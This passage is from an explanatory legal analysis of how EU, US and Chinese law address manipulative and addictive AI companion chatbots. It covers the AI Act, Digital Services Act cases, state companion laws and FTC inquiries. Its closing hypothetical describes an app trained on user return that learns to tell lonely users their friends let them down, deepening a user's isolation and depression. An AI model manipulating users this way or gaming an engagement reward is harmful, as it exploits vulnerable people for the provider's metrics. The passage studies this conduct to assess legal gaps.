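2. These have the aim or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
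3. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no hidden or deceptive technique. The system must again have the aim or effect of distorting behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Fines for breaching either prohibition can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

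The first draft, from 2021, was much narrower, banning subliminal techniques and the exploitation of specific groups defined by age or disability. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it missed what makes AI different. Subliminal techniques hide the content of a message, for example by flashing an image too briefly to notice. Manipulation can work just as well when only the intention is hidden, as when a tobacco company pays influencers to show cigarettes in their posts. The draft also treated only some groups as vulnerable, although machine learning can find any individual's weak points.

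The final text partly answers both objections. It addresses the first by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques. On the second, Article 5(1)(b) now mentions individuals and their social or economic situation, but a person still has to fit one of its categories. Cohen thought an earlier proposal to add economic and social situation did not resolve the criticism.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 are relevant to closed loops because they accept that a system can fall under Article 5(1)(a) without anyone intending it to manipulate, for example if it learned to game human feedback during training. They are more lenient if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable steps to prevent it. They also treat loneliness as something anyone can experience, which in principle keeps it out of Article 5(1)(b), though exploiting it may still breach Article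 5(1)(a). The guidelines don't bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how the law is interpreted.

Mara's separation and sleepless nights would therefore probably not count as protected vulnerabilities. This is a serious gap because temporary states are what a system that adapts in real time is best placed to detect.

### The EU's cases on addictive design

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to mental health. A regulator therefore doesn't have to show that a platform manipulated a particular person.

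The European Commission closed its first case on addictive design in August 2024, when TikTok agreed to withdraw TikTok Lite's reward programme, which had given users points for activities such as watching videos, from the EU. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's main app broke the law through endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can answer. The Commission thought TikTok had given too little attention to signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that its screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. The Commission also opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024, partly over addictive design.

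These cases concern feeds. The platform rules apply to services that spread users' content to the public, so they fit a site where users share characters better than they fit a private conversation.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. The proposal would create no duties until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

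### Companion laws in America and China

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and then every three hours. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

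California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could be misled. When they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit material. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

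An early version of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed, although it came closest to regulating the feedback loop. The remaining provisions deal mostly with disclosure and emergencies.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft forbids providers from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It requires a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over if a user says they intend to kill themselves. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when these become extreme. The final rules may differ. China's draft is clearly on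 the pro-monitoring side of the dispute, although New York's duty to detect suicidal thoughts also requires some monitoring.

### Lawsuits and investigations by American authorities

American authorities can act without a special AI law because state and federal consumer law already prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. The complaint alleges that the company designed characters to entice children, putting engagement ahead of their well-being, and lacked effective age checks and parental controls. It also quotes one founder, Noam Shazeer, describing the product as "really an experimental science". The case tests whether a state can treat a chatbot's design as an unfair practice. Bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from enforcing consumer law, but it restricts collecting the money, and the bankruptcy may leave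 little to pay any penalty.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, began an inquiry in September 2025 into seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm to children. The inquiry was a study, and the FTC did not accuse any company of breaking the law. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

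Several states had sent OpenAI their own subpoena by June in an investigation into user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). Like the private lawsuits, these investigations could reveal useful internal documents.

### A chatbot that nobody told to exploit anyone

Suppose a company trains a companion app on whether users return the next day. The app learns that people who write after midnight and mention being alone come back more often if it suggests that their friends have let them down. No one asked for this behaviour, and the average ratings look fine. Mara uses the app for four months. She stops ringing her sister, sleeps less and becomes severely depressed. She never mentions suicide, and she always knows that she is talking to a machine.

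| Law | Main question | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Did a manipulative technique lead her to a harmful decision she would not otherwise have taken? | Arguably yes, if she can prove the cause |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Did it exploit her age, disability or a specific social or economic situation? | Probably not |
| California's SB 243 | Did the operator make any required disclosure and have a procedure for suicidal users? | Yes, so no violation |
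| New York's companion law | Did it also give the three-hourly reminders? | Yes, so no violation |
| US federal law on unfair practices | Did it cause substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh? | Possibly |

The two companion laws help her least, although they are the only ones in the table written for this kind of product. A company can comply fully with both without changing the reward its system optimises.

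The federal test looks more promising because it doesn't depend on intent, and Mara can't reasonably avoid a tactic she can't see. But the FTC has traditionally given little weight to purely emotional harm. Medical records showing that her health had suffered would strengthen her case.

The company would argue under Article 5(1)(a) that its app did nothing "purposefully". The Commission's guidelines weaken that defence because they cover manipulation that a system learns from feedback. Mara would still have to show that the app, rather than the separation or the move, led her to withdraw from her sister. The company holds the model's replies from before and after training, and comparing them would help show what the model had learned. It also holds other users' records, which might show whether people who received the post-training replies withdrew more often than people who did not.

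If an engineer noticed the pattern and the app was still producing it three months later, the company could no longer call it an accident. This gives a careless company a reason not to look for such patterns, unless the law also penalises failing to test. The guidelines partly address this, because a provider that never checked for manipulation would struggle to show that it had taken suitable steps to prevent it.
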